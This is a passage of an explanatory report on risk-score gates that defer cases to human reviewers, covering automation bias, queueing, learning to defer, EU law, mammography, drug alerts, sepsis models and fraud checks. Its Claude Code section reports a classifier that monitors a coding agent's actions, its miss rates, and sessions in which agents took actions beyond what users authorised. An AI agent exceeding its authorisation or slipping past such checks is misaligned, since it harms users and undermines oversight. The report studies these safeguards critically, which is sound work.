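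The heart-sound and mammogram experiments count against that explanation, since their participants were medically trained and the tasks were familiar. Still, no patient's health depended on the answers, and reviewers may be more careful when a patient could be harmed. Training or selection may also matter. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the United States Military Academy were less likely than the general public to follow wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks.

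### What the reviewer sees

The gate's designers decide what appears on the reviewer's screen. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) tested several messages on people who classified images that a model had deferred. With no information about the model, they got 58.4 percent right. When told only that the model had deferred the image, they got 61.9 percent right, perhaps because they expected a difficult image and concentrated harder. Showing the model's answer reduced accuracy from 60.2 to 57.8 percent. These effects are small, but obtaining them requires only a change to the screen. A hospital could mark a renewal as deferred and hide the AI's recommendation and risk score. The heart-sound experiment suggests that showing them after the physician has decided could still do harm.

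There is less evidence that explaining how the machine works helps. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an automated aid recommended manoeuvring left or right, and some participants had a display meant to show how it worked. Participants with the display followed 60.6 percent of the wrong recommendations, compared with 51.3 percent for those without it. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), but there is no sign that the display helped.

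General warnings don't seem to help much either. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which people classified samples by the proportion of dark and light cells. On the samples where the AI gave wrong advice, people made errors 35 percent of the time without a warning that it could be wrong, 32 percent with a warning, and 4 percent without the AI.

None of these experiments tested a specific reason for deferral, such as "no potassium result on file". Such a reason should be more useful than a score or a general warning because it gives the physician something to check. It could also narrow the physician's attention, so that they see a normal potassium result and close the case without looking for a second problem. A hospital could test for this by planting cases that contain two problems.

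*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with an AI's help. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A form that lets reviewers approve with one click but requires a written reason to refuse is therefore likely to produce more wrong approvals.

### Approval prompts and rare dangers

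Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user's permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 percent of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 percent. The approval rate alone proves little, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent of commands if 97 percent were safe. The rejection rate for plans is more suggestive. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval, which arrive less often and are easier to judge as a whole.

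Anthropic also ran a planted-case test with 1,053 paid testers in a coding study. It replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

With the prescription gate's costs, a deferral band would be justified only from 0.074 to 0.093 if reviewers caught 13.6 percent of harmful cases, and not at all if they caught 5 percent.

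*Auto mode* replaces most of these prompts. Fixed rules permit actions that can do little damage, such as reading files, and a language model checks the rest against a list of forbidden kinds of action. If the model blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer alternative. A person has to step in after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The model's verdict on the same command may vary, so the gate is only partly deterministic.

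In the test with the planted commands, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89 percent. The testers refused only six of the 116 it let through. If the same people had reviewed everything auto mode permitted, the catch rate would have risen only to 89.6 percent, and they would have had to answer all the prompts.

Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its own product, and the testers had less at stake than programmers whose own files are at risk. The company also reports that 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of flagged auto mode sessions. That comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. An earlier version of the model missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond what a user authorised. Anthropic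 concludes that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of important systems.

Too many deferrals can also make people switch the gate off. In June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands skip the prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks disabled. Complete mediation then fails because some actions run unchecked. Physicians who override drug alerts and traders who dismiss on-screen warnings behave similarly.

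#### When most deferred cases look alike

People miss more targets when targets are rare, typically 10 percent of cases or fewer. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*, and researchers have found it in airport and breast cancer screening. The Claude Code result fits this pattern.

*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on deferred cases in which people were worse at recognising a type of image when it was more common. The experiment had 226 people classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or non-smooth. People recognised 62 percent of the smooth galaxies when 90 percent of the images were smooth, 72 percent when half were, and 79 percent when 10 percent were. The pattern was the same for non-smooth galaxies.

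After a long run of identical answers, participants in the two unbalanced groups were more likely to be wrong when they switched to the other answer. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expected a more even mix. If so, physicians reviewing 100 deferred renewals, 94 of them harmless, might start to refuse harmless ones because so many approvals in a row feel wrong.

The two results may differ because the galaxy participants had to judge every image, while the coding testers wanted to get back to their work. The difference in how often the danger turns up, once in 50 prompts versus once in ten, may also matter. Either way, the reviewer's accuracy depends on which other cases the gate defers. Pesenti and colleagues showed on chest X-rays how much a gate can change this mix. The rarer diagnosis made up 3.2 percent of the training images, but three methods that each deferred about 10 percent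 of all test cases deferred between 38 and 48 percent of the cases with that diagnosis. They recommend telling reviewers that the mix may be uneven, but they have not tested whether this helps.

### Queues

With fixed thresholds, the number of deferred cases rises in step with the number of requests, but waiting times rise much faster. Suppose that a service receives 1,000 renewal requests a day and defers 45 of them, and that its physicians can review 50. If requests arrive at random and reviews vary in length, the average time from deferral to decision in the simplest queueing model is

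$$
\frac{1}{\text{capacity} - \text{load}} = \frac{1}{50 - 45} = 0.2 \text{ days}
$$

If requests rise by 9 percent, the gate defers 49 a day and the average time rises to about a full day. If they rise by 20 percent, it defers 54 a day and the queue never clears. After 50 days, about 200 patients are waiting, which is four days' work.

If each day of waiting costs as much as a review, deferring a renewal now costs 5 instead of 1, and the best thresholds with perfect reviewers become 0.05 and 0.50. A gate that still uses 0.01 and 0.90 sends physicians a renewal with a risk of 0.02, even though deferring it costs 5 and permitting it costs 2. Once the wait exceeds about eight days, no renewal is worth deferring. Overworked physicians are also likely to catch fewer harmful cases, which narrows the deferral band further.

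Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive the best threshold for a language model that can either answer a question or send it to a queue of experts. Let $h$ be the probability that the model's answer is correct, $c_e$ the cost of a wrong answer, and $M_t(b)$ the cost of adding one more case at time $t$ when $b$ cases are already waiting. The system should defer when

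$$
c_e(1-h) > M_t(b) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad h < 1 - \frac{M_t(b)}{c_e}
$$

$M_t(b)$ covers the review itself and the extra waiting the case will cause, including for cases that join the queue later. When the added waiting would do more harm, the system answers more questions itself, and when the queue is full it has to answer all of them. In a simulation with 50,000 medical exam questions, ignoring the queue did no harm while the experts kept up, but it did a lot of harm once they fell behind.

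The derivation assumes that experts always give the right answer. An attacker can also flood the queue with doubtful requests to make the system accept answers it would normally defer. Errico's AARM, the specification for controls on agents, instead denies further actions once too many are waiting. That is safer against attack, but in a prescription service it would leave patients without medicine on the busiest days.

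A hospital could instead approve a second pair of thresholds in advance, such as 0.05 and 0.50, and switch to it when the wait reaches four days. As with a shared budget, the record must then include the queue length, and patients with identical files may get different outcomes, which the hospital would have to defend.

Saketos and colleagues also address the problem that such a system gets feedback on whether an answer was right only if it deferred the case and an expert has finished the review. If it wrongly treats a certain level of confidence as safe early on, it stops deferring those cases and the mistake is never detected. Their algorithm therefore starts from a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy and defers until enough reviews show that the model is reliable. A gate with fixed thresholds has the same problem unless somebody checks a sample of the cases it permits.

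### Learning to defer

The gate's thresholds use one average figure for how often reviewers are right. *Learning to defer*, the main rival to fixed thresholds, predicts this for each case and gives the decision to whoever is more likely to be correct. In its basic form, the system defers case $x$ when

$$
P(\text{expert is correct} \mid x) \;\ge\; \max_{k} P(\text{answer } k \text{ is correct} \mid x)
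$$

Suppose a model is 70 percent sure of its answer on each of two X-rays. The radiologist is right on 95 percent of cases like the first and 60 percent of cases like the second. A fixed rule that defers everything below 80 percent sends both to the radiologist, for an average accuracy of 77.5 percent. Learning to defer sends only the first, keeps the model's answer on the second, and reaches 82.5 percent. The gain comes from the radiologist being more accurate on one case than the other. If the radiologist were equally accurate on both, a fixed threshold set at that accuracy would do just as well.

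A hospital can get part of this gain without a learned rule by setting separate fixed thresholds for each drug. If its physicians never refuse harmless renewals, and catch 90 percent of the harmful ones for one drug and 30 percent for another, the best fixed thresholds are 0.011 and 0.45 for the first drug and 0.033 and 0.11 for the second.

#### Reviewers who change during the day

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) extends the method to experts whose accuracy changes over time. It cites a study of 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly identified as healthy, fell from 82.7 percent in the early morning to 71.7 percent in the late morning. If specificity fell similarly among physicians who review renewals, the extra needless refusals would raise the best permit threshold from about 0.027 to 0.037 in one morning, even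 if the physicians still caught every harmful renewal.

The system that Mou and colleagues propose tracks whether the expert's recent decisions were right and defers less when the expert's accuracy drops. It did better than ordinary learning to defer on image classification, chest X-rays and hate speech, but the experts were simulated. The system also needs feedback on each decision soon after it is made. Mou and colleagues tested it with late and missing feedback, but a harmful renewal may take weeks to show, which is too late for the system to defer less while the physician is tired.

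#### Data, stability and audit

To train such a system, a hospital needs cases with known outcomes and a record of each physician's decisions on them. Every physician would have to judge many of the same cases, and a new physician would start with no record. The method also assumes that reviewers are as accurate on deferred cases as they were on the training cases. That did not hold in the galaxy experiment, where people's accuracy changed with the mix of cases they received.

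Training can become unstable when there are several experts to choose from. The usual method divides probability among the possible answers and the experts together. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under this method, each expert who is right about a case increases that case's weight in training. If six of eight experts are right, the case counts seven times as much as in ordinary training. Cases that most experts get right tend to be easy, so the system focuses on them more than on the close calls where the choice between model and expert matters.

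One published remedy rewards only the highest-scoring expert among those who are right. Training then lowers the scores of the others, even though they were also right, so the system can stop sending cases to a specialist in a rare disease because a generalist started with a slightly higher score.

Montreuil and colleagues instead estimate each expert's accuracy separately from the model's answer. Their comparison on three real datasets supports this design. Their method beat the model working without experts on all three, while each of the older methods failed to do so on at least one.

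Learning to defer is also harder to audit. An auditor can replay a decision if the hospital has stored the trained system and all its inputs, but has no approved limit to compare it with. A person can check all 18 combinations of inputs to the prescription rule by hand, but can't do this for a learned system. In the version that adapts to tired experts, a patient's renewal could go to the machine because the physician had just made a mistake about another patient. A hospital would also keep a continuous record of each physician's predicted errors, which physicians may resist.

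These drawbacks are easier to justify when outcomes are known quickly and the same experts handle many cases. In a prescription service, separate fixed thresholds for each drug seem better, with planted cases to test how reliable the reviewers are.

### What the law counts as human review

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The exceptions are narrower for decisions that use health data. In most permitted cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

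If a European hospital used the prescription gate, a block without review would probably fall under Article 22, because losing a needed medicine is a significant effect. An automatic permit might too. A deferred case would not, as long as the physician really decides it. *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018), from the EU's data protection authorities, requires oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome, and token review does not count.

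The EU's Court of Justice extended the article to scores in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated how likely people were to repay, passed the score to banks, and argued that the banks made the decisions. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. Otherwise neither company would have to answer for the score, since the agency would not be deciding and the bank would not know how the agency had calculated it.

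A gate that blocks every renewal with a risk score of 0.90 or more depends entirely on the score. The judgment concerned contracts, but by the same reasoning, the law could treat a vendor who supplies the score to a hospital as making the decision. It is unclear whether adding a reviewer who almost always follows the score would change that. Frequent agreement doesn't prove that the review is a formality, because the scores may be good. A hospital therefore needs other evidence, such as how often its physicians reject errors planted to test them.

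The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the review more directly. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, expect most clinical AI tools to count as high-risk, and cite a survey in which only 26 percent of hospital representatives felt ready for the new duties.

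The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties since Dennstädt and colleagues gave their start date as August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

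Neither article specifies what share of errors reviewers must catch. A hospital could train its physicians about automation bias, let them override the AI, and still have reviewers who pass half of the harmful cases.

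## Gates in medical screening and prescribing

Many European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram in case one makes a mistake. Radiologists are scarce, so the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether programmes could use an AI risk score to choose which scans need two readers.

### One reader or two

The trial's AI system, Transpara, gives each scan a score from 1 to 10. Its makers calibrated the scale so that about a tenth of scans receive each whole-number score. A score of 10 therefore puts a scan among the riskiest tenth and is not a probability of cancer. Scans that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and scans that scored 10 went to two.

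The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. It also flagged the riskiest 1 percent, and the radiologists had instructions to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. On 342 occasions the software could not analyse a scan, and the system failed closed by sending the scan for standard reading without AI.

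Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screenings.

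| | AI-supported | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The threshold accounts for almost all of the 44 percent cut in readings. The calculated total is 61,257 readings, within nine of the reported total. It consists of one reading per woman, a second for the 3,800 scans that scored 10 and the 368 without a score, and two for each of the 2,023 meetings on difficult cases.

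The AI group's 76 extra cancers were most likely found because of the marks on the images and the radiologists' knowledge of the score. The threshold can't explain them, since it took the second reader away from most scans. An earlier meta-analysis found that two readers detect 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one reader does, so this change should have lowered the AI group's count by about 20. The trial tested the routing and the marks together, so it doesn't show how either would perform alone. A third group, with the marks and two readers for every scan, would have separated their effects.

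#### The result on interval cancers

Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome because they include the cancers that screening missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20 percent more interval cancers for the reduced workload, and the upper end of the confidence interval is just inside that limit.

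Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the result as "fewer missed cancer cases". The trial did count fewer missed cases, but if the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 41 percent of the time. The trial supports the weaker but still valuable claim that a screening programme can manage with little more than half the readings and probably not miss more cancers.

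Screening found 76 extra cancers, but interval cancers fell by only 11. If all 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next screening, interval cancers should have fallen by about that many, so most of the extra cancers must have been slower-growing. Some would have turned up at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have harmed anyone. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the low-grade early cancers that are most likely to be harmless, which favours the first explanation.

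But earlier detection does not always help. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial on ovarian cancer in which patients who restarted treatment as soon as a blood marker rose did not live longer than those who waited for signs of relapse. MASAI followed women for two years, which is too short to show whether the extra detections save lives.

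#### What would happen without the radiologist

At least one radiologist read every scan in MASAI, so the trial did not test an AI that clears or recalls women by itself. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report enough detail on the first 40,000 women in the AI group to show what such a system would have to get right.

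| Risk score | Readers | Scans | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | one | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | one | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

Letting the AI clear every scan that scores 7 or less would remove about two thirds of the remaining readings and miss six of the 244 cancers found. A radiologist found those six after seeing a low score, which may have made the radiologist less watchful, and any cancers the radiologist overlooked are not in the table. An image score also does not reflect a lump that a woman reports at her appointment. Among scans that scored 1 to 9, reported symptoms led to 114 of the 440 recalls.

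The software flagged 490 women's scans as extra-high risk. Radiologists recalled 189 of these women, and 136 had cancer. Automatically recalling all 490 would have brought back another 301 women and raised the total number of recalls by 35 percent.

The table also shows the trade-off in lowering the threshold. If every scan scoring 8 or more had been read by two radiologists, about 98 percent of the cancers found would have been in the double-read group, compared with 85 percent in the trial, and the saving in readings would have dropped from 44 to about 36 percent. We don't know how many more cancers the second reader would have found. A programme that starts with less experienced radiologists might still prefer the lower threshold, because only radiologists with more than two years' experience read scans alone in MASAI, and all the reading took place at one clinic.

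Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, used the threshold only to add scrutiny. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a scan above a set risk score went to the radiologists' joint meeting even if none of them had selected it. A wrong low score does no harm as long as two radiologists still read every scan, but this design saves no work, since that would require using the score to remove a reader.

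### A drug alert that was hard to override

Blocking can also cause harm, and the clearest evidence comes from a trial that didn't involve AI. Warfarin, a blood thinner, can cause serious bleeding if a patient also takes the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Brian Strom and colleagues built a "nearly hard stop" into the ordering software of two Philadelphia hospitals. If a clinician ordered one drug for a patient already taking the other, the software refused the order and offered only a limited way to override it. They reported the results in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (2010).

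The trial randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the new alert or to standard practice. An alert counted as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 57.2 percent of the alerts in the hard-stop group (111 of 194) and 13.5 percent in the control group (20 of 148), a difference that few interventions to change prescribing achieve.

The trial nevertheless stopped early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed, the antibiotic for two and warfarin for the other two. Both drugs treat or prevent conditions that can kill, so giving them together is sometimes less dangerous than withholding one, and a rule based only on the two drug names can't distinguish those cases.

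The trial didn't measure bleeding, so it doesn't show whether the alert did more harm than good. For every 100 alerts, the hard stop prevented about 44 more repeat orders than standard practice and caused about two harmful delays. If a delay is as bad as a serious bleed, the alert breaks even when about 4.7 percent of the prevented combinations would have caused a serious bleed. This estimate is uncertain because the trial recorded only four harmful delays. The true rate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 5.2 per 100 alerts, which puts the break-even point between about 1 and 12 percent.

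This is $B$ in the cost derivation, the cost of blocking a harmless act, and the trial shows why hospitals tend to set it too low. The designers knew about the bleeding they wanted to prevent, but they learned of the delays only because somebody was monitoring the patients. Blocking treatment for a sick inpatient can also do more harm with every hour, so a hard rule for such patients needs a person who can lift it quickly at any time of day.

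#### Softer alerts

Most prescribing alerts let clinicians dismiss the warning, and they very often do. A review by van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), found override rates between 49 and 96 percent. Requiring a response doesn't necessarily help. In a trial, Strom and colleagues tested an active-response alert about warfarin and common painkillers. Clinicians dropped the order after 25 percent of these alerts, compared with 28 percent of the ordinary passive ones.

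A high override rate does not prove that clinicians are careless, because many overrides are appropriate. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014), Nanji and colleagues examined 157,483 alerts and found that prescribers overrode 52.6 percent. They reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged about 53 percent of them appropriate. By those figures, prescribers wrongly dismissed roughly a quarter of all alerts, and slightly more than a quarter should not have interrupted anyone.

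Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026), in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, blame this kind of fatigue partly on fixed thresholds that ignore the patient's circumstances. In kidney care, for example, the right response to a result depends on its trend and on what else is wrong with the patient. This is a fair criticism of alerts based on a single number, but it does not show that a more elaborate system would interrupt people less. The paper proposes AI agents as the answer but reports no trial of one.

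An alert that anyone can dismiss leaves the decision with the person who has already made it, so it is neither a block nor a proper deferral. Deferring to a pharmacist brings in someone new but adds a wait.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic's pilot in Utah, which began in 2026, goes further than any of these systems because the AI can complete a prescription renewal without a clinician. The pilot covers only a closed list of drugs, which excludes controlled substances, painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Doctronic says its system passes a request to a physician whenever it is uncertain.

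In the pilot, physicians had to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the AI could issue renewals in that class on its own. If the physicians object to none of the 250, the state can be 95 percent confident that they would object to fewer than about 1.2 percent of such renewals. That limit is close to the prescription gate's permit threshold of 1 percent.

A batch of 250 renewal requests is less reassuring about how the AI handles dangerous ones. If 1 percent of patients who ask for a renewal should not get one, the batch would contain two or three of them on average, and there is an 8 percent chance that it would contain none. An AI that approved everything could therefore pass. Planted cases would better test whether the system refuses when it should, as they do for human reviewers.

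Counting by class also hides differences between drugs. If one drug makes up 90 percent of the renewals in a class of ten drugs, the other nine share about 25 reviewed cases. A physician who sees the same incomplete record as the AI will often make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't rule out harm from a missing blood test or an unreported pregnancy.

The figure that Doctronic gave regulators before the pilot has similar limits. Politico reported in January 2026 that the AI's treatment plan matched the physicians' in all but four of 500 urgent care cases (99.2 percent). The comparison covered diagnosis and treatment of new complaints rather than prescription renewals, and it measured agreement with physicians rather than patient outcomes. To measure harm, the state would have to follow patients after an automatic renewal and compare them with similar patients who renewed through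 a doctor's office.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is harder to gate than a prescription because there is no proposed action for the software to block. The software monitors every patient and interrupts the staff when a score crosses a threshold. A low score changes nothing, which is dangerous for a patient with undetected sepsis.

Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, included such a score in its product, and hundreds of hospitals used it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues independently tested the score on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They used an alert threshold of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended.

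The score reached the threshold in 6,971 stays, or 18 percent. Sepsis occurred in 843 of those, so about seven in eight alerts were false. The score missed another 1,709 patients with sepsis, two thirds of the total. Doctors had spotted most of the 843 themselves, and only 183 had not received antibiotics promptly, so the score gave one useful warning for every 38 patients flagged.

Changing the threshold would not have fixed the model. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it scored the patient with sepsis higher only 63 percent of the time, so a lower threshold would have found more cases but also produced even more false alerts.

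In 2022 Epic changed that first version of the model, along with its definition of sepsis, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. Kamran and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), found that the original model's score did much worse when they counted only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to act on their suspicions, it did about as well as guessing. Some of the score's apparent ability to predict sepsis had therefore come from the doctors' own orders, which may be why Epic had overestimated the model.

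#### Alerts that may have saved lives

Other sepsis alerts have better results. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied one called TREWS at five American hospitals. Among patients flagged before they had received antibiotics, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower, after adjustment, when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when the alert waited longer. But the delays weren't assigned at random, and clinicians may have responded fastest on well-staffed wards, where patients would have done better anyway.

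COMPOSER, a system at the University of California San Diego, has the kind of third outcome a deferring gate needs. It checks whether a patient resembles the cases in its training data, and if not, it labels the case "indeterminate" instead of giving a score. Boussina and colleagues (2024) compared two emergency departments before and after they introduced it and estimated that in-hospital mortality among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points. Other changes in care over the same period could account for some of the fall.

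The strongest evidence comes from one of the simplest rules. In *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (2024), Arabi and colleagues switched on an alert in 45 wards of five Saudi hospitals, in a random order. It fired when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered consciousness. Among about 60,000 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15 percent lower with the alert, after adjustment. The result shows that a fixed threshold can help if it reaches staff who are ready to act, and that the quality of the response may matter as much as the quality of the score. It is not evidence that AI scores work, because the alert used no learned model.

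### Gates on model updates

When a hospital updates its model, the effect of an unchanged threshold can change. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a mammography model on the same scale of 1 to 10. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1 percent of the cancers found at screening, and the newer version gave it to 93.5 percent. A clinic that sends only scans that score 10 to two readers would send more of these cancers to them after the update, but its gate would no longer be the one it had tested. The share of interval cancers, which screening misses, that scored 10 stayed at about 45 percent.

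A gate can also decide whether the new version goes into use. Under guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration completed in August 2025, a manufacturer can specify planned changes and their limits in advance, and changes within those limits need no new application. The guidance leaves the actual numbers open. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, propose a fixed rule to fill the gap and try it on a model that detects sepsis. The rule stops at the first line that applies:

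1. REJECT the update if it catches less than 65 percent of sepsis cases on a fixed test set.
2. Send it to CLINICAL REVIEW if it catches less than 66 percent, if it correctly clears less than 60 percent of patients without sepsis, or if its catch rate is more than 1.5 points below the first model's 72.3 percent.
3. Give it CONDITIONAL APPROVAL, with extra monitoring, if a drift score between 0.30 and 0.70 shows that the newest patients differ moderately from earlier ones.
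4. Otherwise, APPROVE it.

A separate ALARM goes off if the model already in use does badly on the newest patients or if the drift score is above 0.90.

| Update | Newest data | Sepsis cases caught | Drift score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | same hospital | 72.3–75.3% | 0.000 | APPROVE |
| 6 | a second hospital | 80.9% | 0.412 | CONDITIONAL APPROVAL |
| 7 | clean, after training on the second hospital's data | 70.2% | 0.000 | CLINICAL REVIEW |
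| 8 | 100 patients with distorted values | 69.7% | 1.000 | APPROVE, with ALARM |
| 9 | clean | 82.4% | 0.029 | APPROVE |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 42.8% | 1.000 | REJECT, with ALARM |

Afdideh and colleagues designed updates 6 to 10 to produce each kind of decision, and they call the thresholds illustrative. The table therefore tests the software but does not provide evidence that the rule protects patients.

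Even as a software test, it shows that the rule is not monotonic, since worse evidence can lead to a more lenient decision. Update 8 caught fewer cases than update 7 and came with far greater drift, yet the gate approved update 8 and sent update 7 to review. One reason is that the drift check tests only for moderate drift, so a score of 1.000 passes. The other reason is the alarm. In the paper's own comparison with simpler versions of the rule, the version without the alarm sends update 8 to CLINICAL REVIEW.

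Afdideh and colleagues defend this result by arguing that trouble with the old model is a reason to replace it sooner. Their argument is unconvincing because the new model has not been shown to work on the kind of patients who triggered the alarm. It was approved on the fixed test set, which contains no such patients.

Update 9 was approved because the comparison with the first model covers only the sepsis cases caught. It wrongly flagged 14.4 percent of patients without sepsis, more than twice the first model's 6.7 percent. A hospital that had dealt with the Epic alerts would also want a limit on the increase in false alarms.

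#### Testing the drift score on real data

A separate test used real differences between two hospitals. With batches of 100 patients, the drift score was higher for every batch from the second hospital than for any batch from the first. But none of those scores reached the threshold of 0.30, so the gate would have detected nothing. With batches of 200 patients, it detected 11 percent of the second hospital's batches, and with 500 it detected all of them. A small hospital that used the published threshold could wait months for a warning, even though a batch of 100 patients may be enough to show the change.

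The score also does not detect a change in risk if the patients look the same as before. The paper acknowledges that the sepsis model does not predict sepsis in advance, because it uses measurements from the patient's entire stay in intensive care, including those from after sepsis began.

The same paper applies a simpler version of the rule to a model that outlines brain tumours on scans, this time with real changes in the patients. An update had to do at least as well on a fixed test set as the last approved version, which had an overlap score of 0.742 (1 is a perfect match with the experts' outlines). The gate rejected the next five updates, which scored between 0.698 and 0.723. On the newest patients, however, the four rejected updates with a recorded result scored between 0.900 and 0.931, compared with 0.892 for the approved version. Those batches may have been easier. But if the hospital's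 patients had changed, the gate was blocking better models to protect performance on a kind of patient the hospital saw less often. Allowing a drop of slightly more than 0.019 would have led the gate to approve all five updates.

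## Payment and trading limits in use

Banks and trading firms used automatic limits long before AI agents existed, and their regulators have published detailed accounts of failures. In payments, the risk score usually comes from a statistical model, often one that a bank or its supplier trained by machine learning. The trading failures at Citigroup in 2022 and Knight Capital in 2012 involved automated trading but no machine learning, so they are good evidence about limits and warnings but not about the reliability of AI risk scores.

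### Fraud scores and extra authentication

When a customer pays online, the bank's software scores the payment for fraud using facts such as the amount, the device and the customer's past spending. The bank approves payments with low scores and refuses those with very high ones. For scores in between, it defers the decision and asks for *strong customer authentication*: at least two independent proofs of identity from three categories, which are something the customer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). The customer usually supplies these within seconds.

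The best thresholds depend on how much fraud the extra check stops. Suppose that approving a fraudulent payment of €200 costs the bank €200, refusing an honest one costs €10, and each authentication costs €0.10. Suppose also that 2 percent of honest customers give up or fail the check. The formulas for an imperfect medical test then give these thresholds on the probability of fraud:

| Fraud that authentication stops | Approve at or below | Refuse at or above |
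|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.17% | 33% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 5.1% |
| 10%, and the bank bears only 15% of the loss | 9.4% | 26% |

The first row applies when a thief has stolen card details but not the customer's phone. The second applies when a scam persuades customers to send the money themselves, because they will also pass the authentication check. In that case, the bank should ask for authentication much less often and refuse payments much sooner.

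The Paypers' *What PSD3 and PSR change for fraud prevention* (2026) reports a webinar in which two consultants said that such scams now make up about 70 percent of fraud in credit transfers (payments straight from one bank account to another). They also cited official figures showing that customers bore about 85 percent of the losses from credit transfer fraud in 2024. As the third row of the table shows, a bank that counts only its own 15 percent of the loss would choose thresholds five or six times as lenient as one that counts all of it.

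The consultants also said that card payments with strong authentication have about half the fraud rate of those without it. This is weak evidence of how much authentication reduces fraud. Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the EU's authentication rules often don't apply, so location may explain part of the difference. But banks tend to skip authentication for the payments they consider safest, which would make authentication look less effective than it is.

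### A limit that depends on the fraud rate

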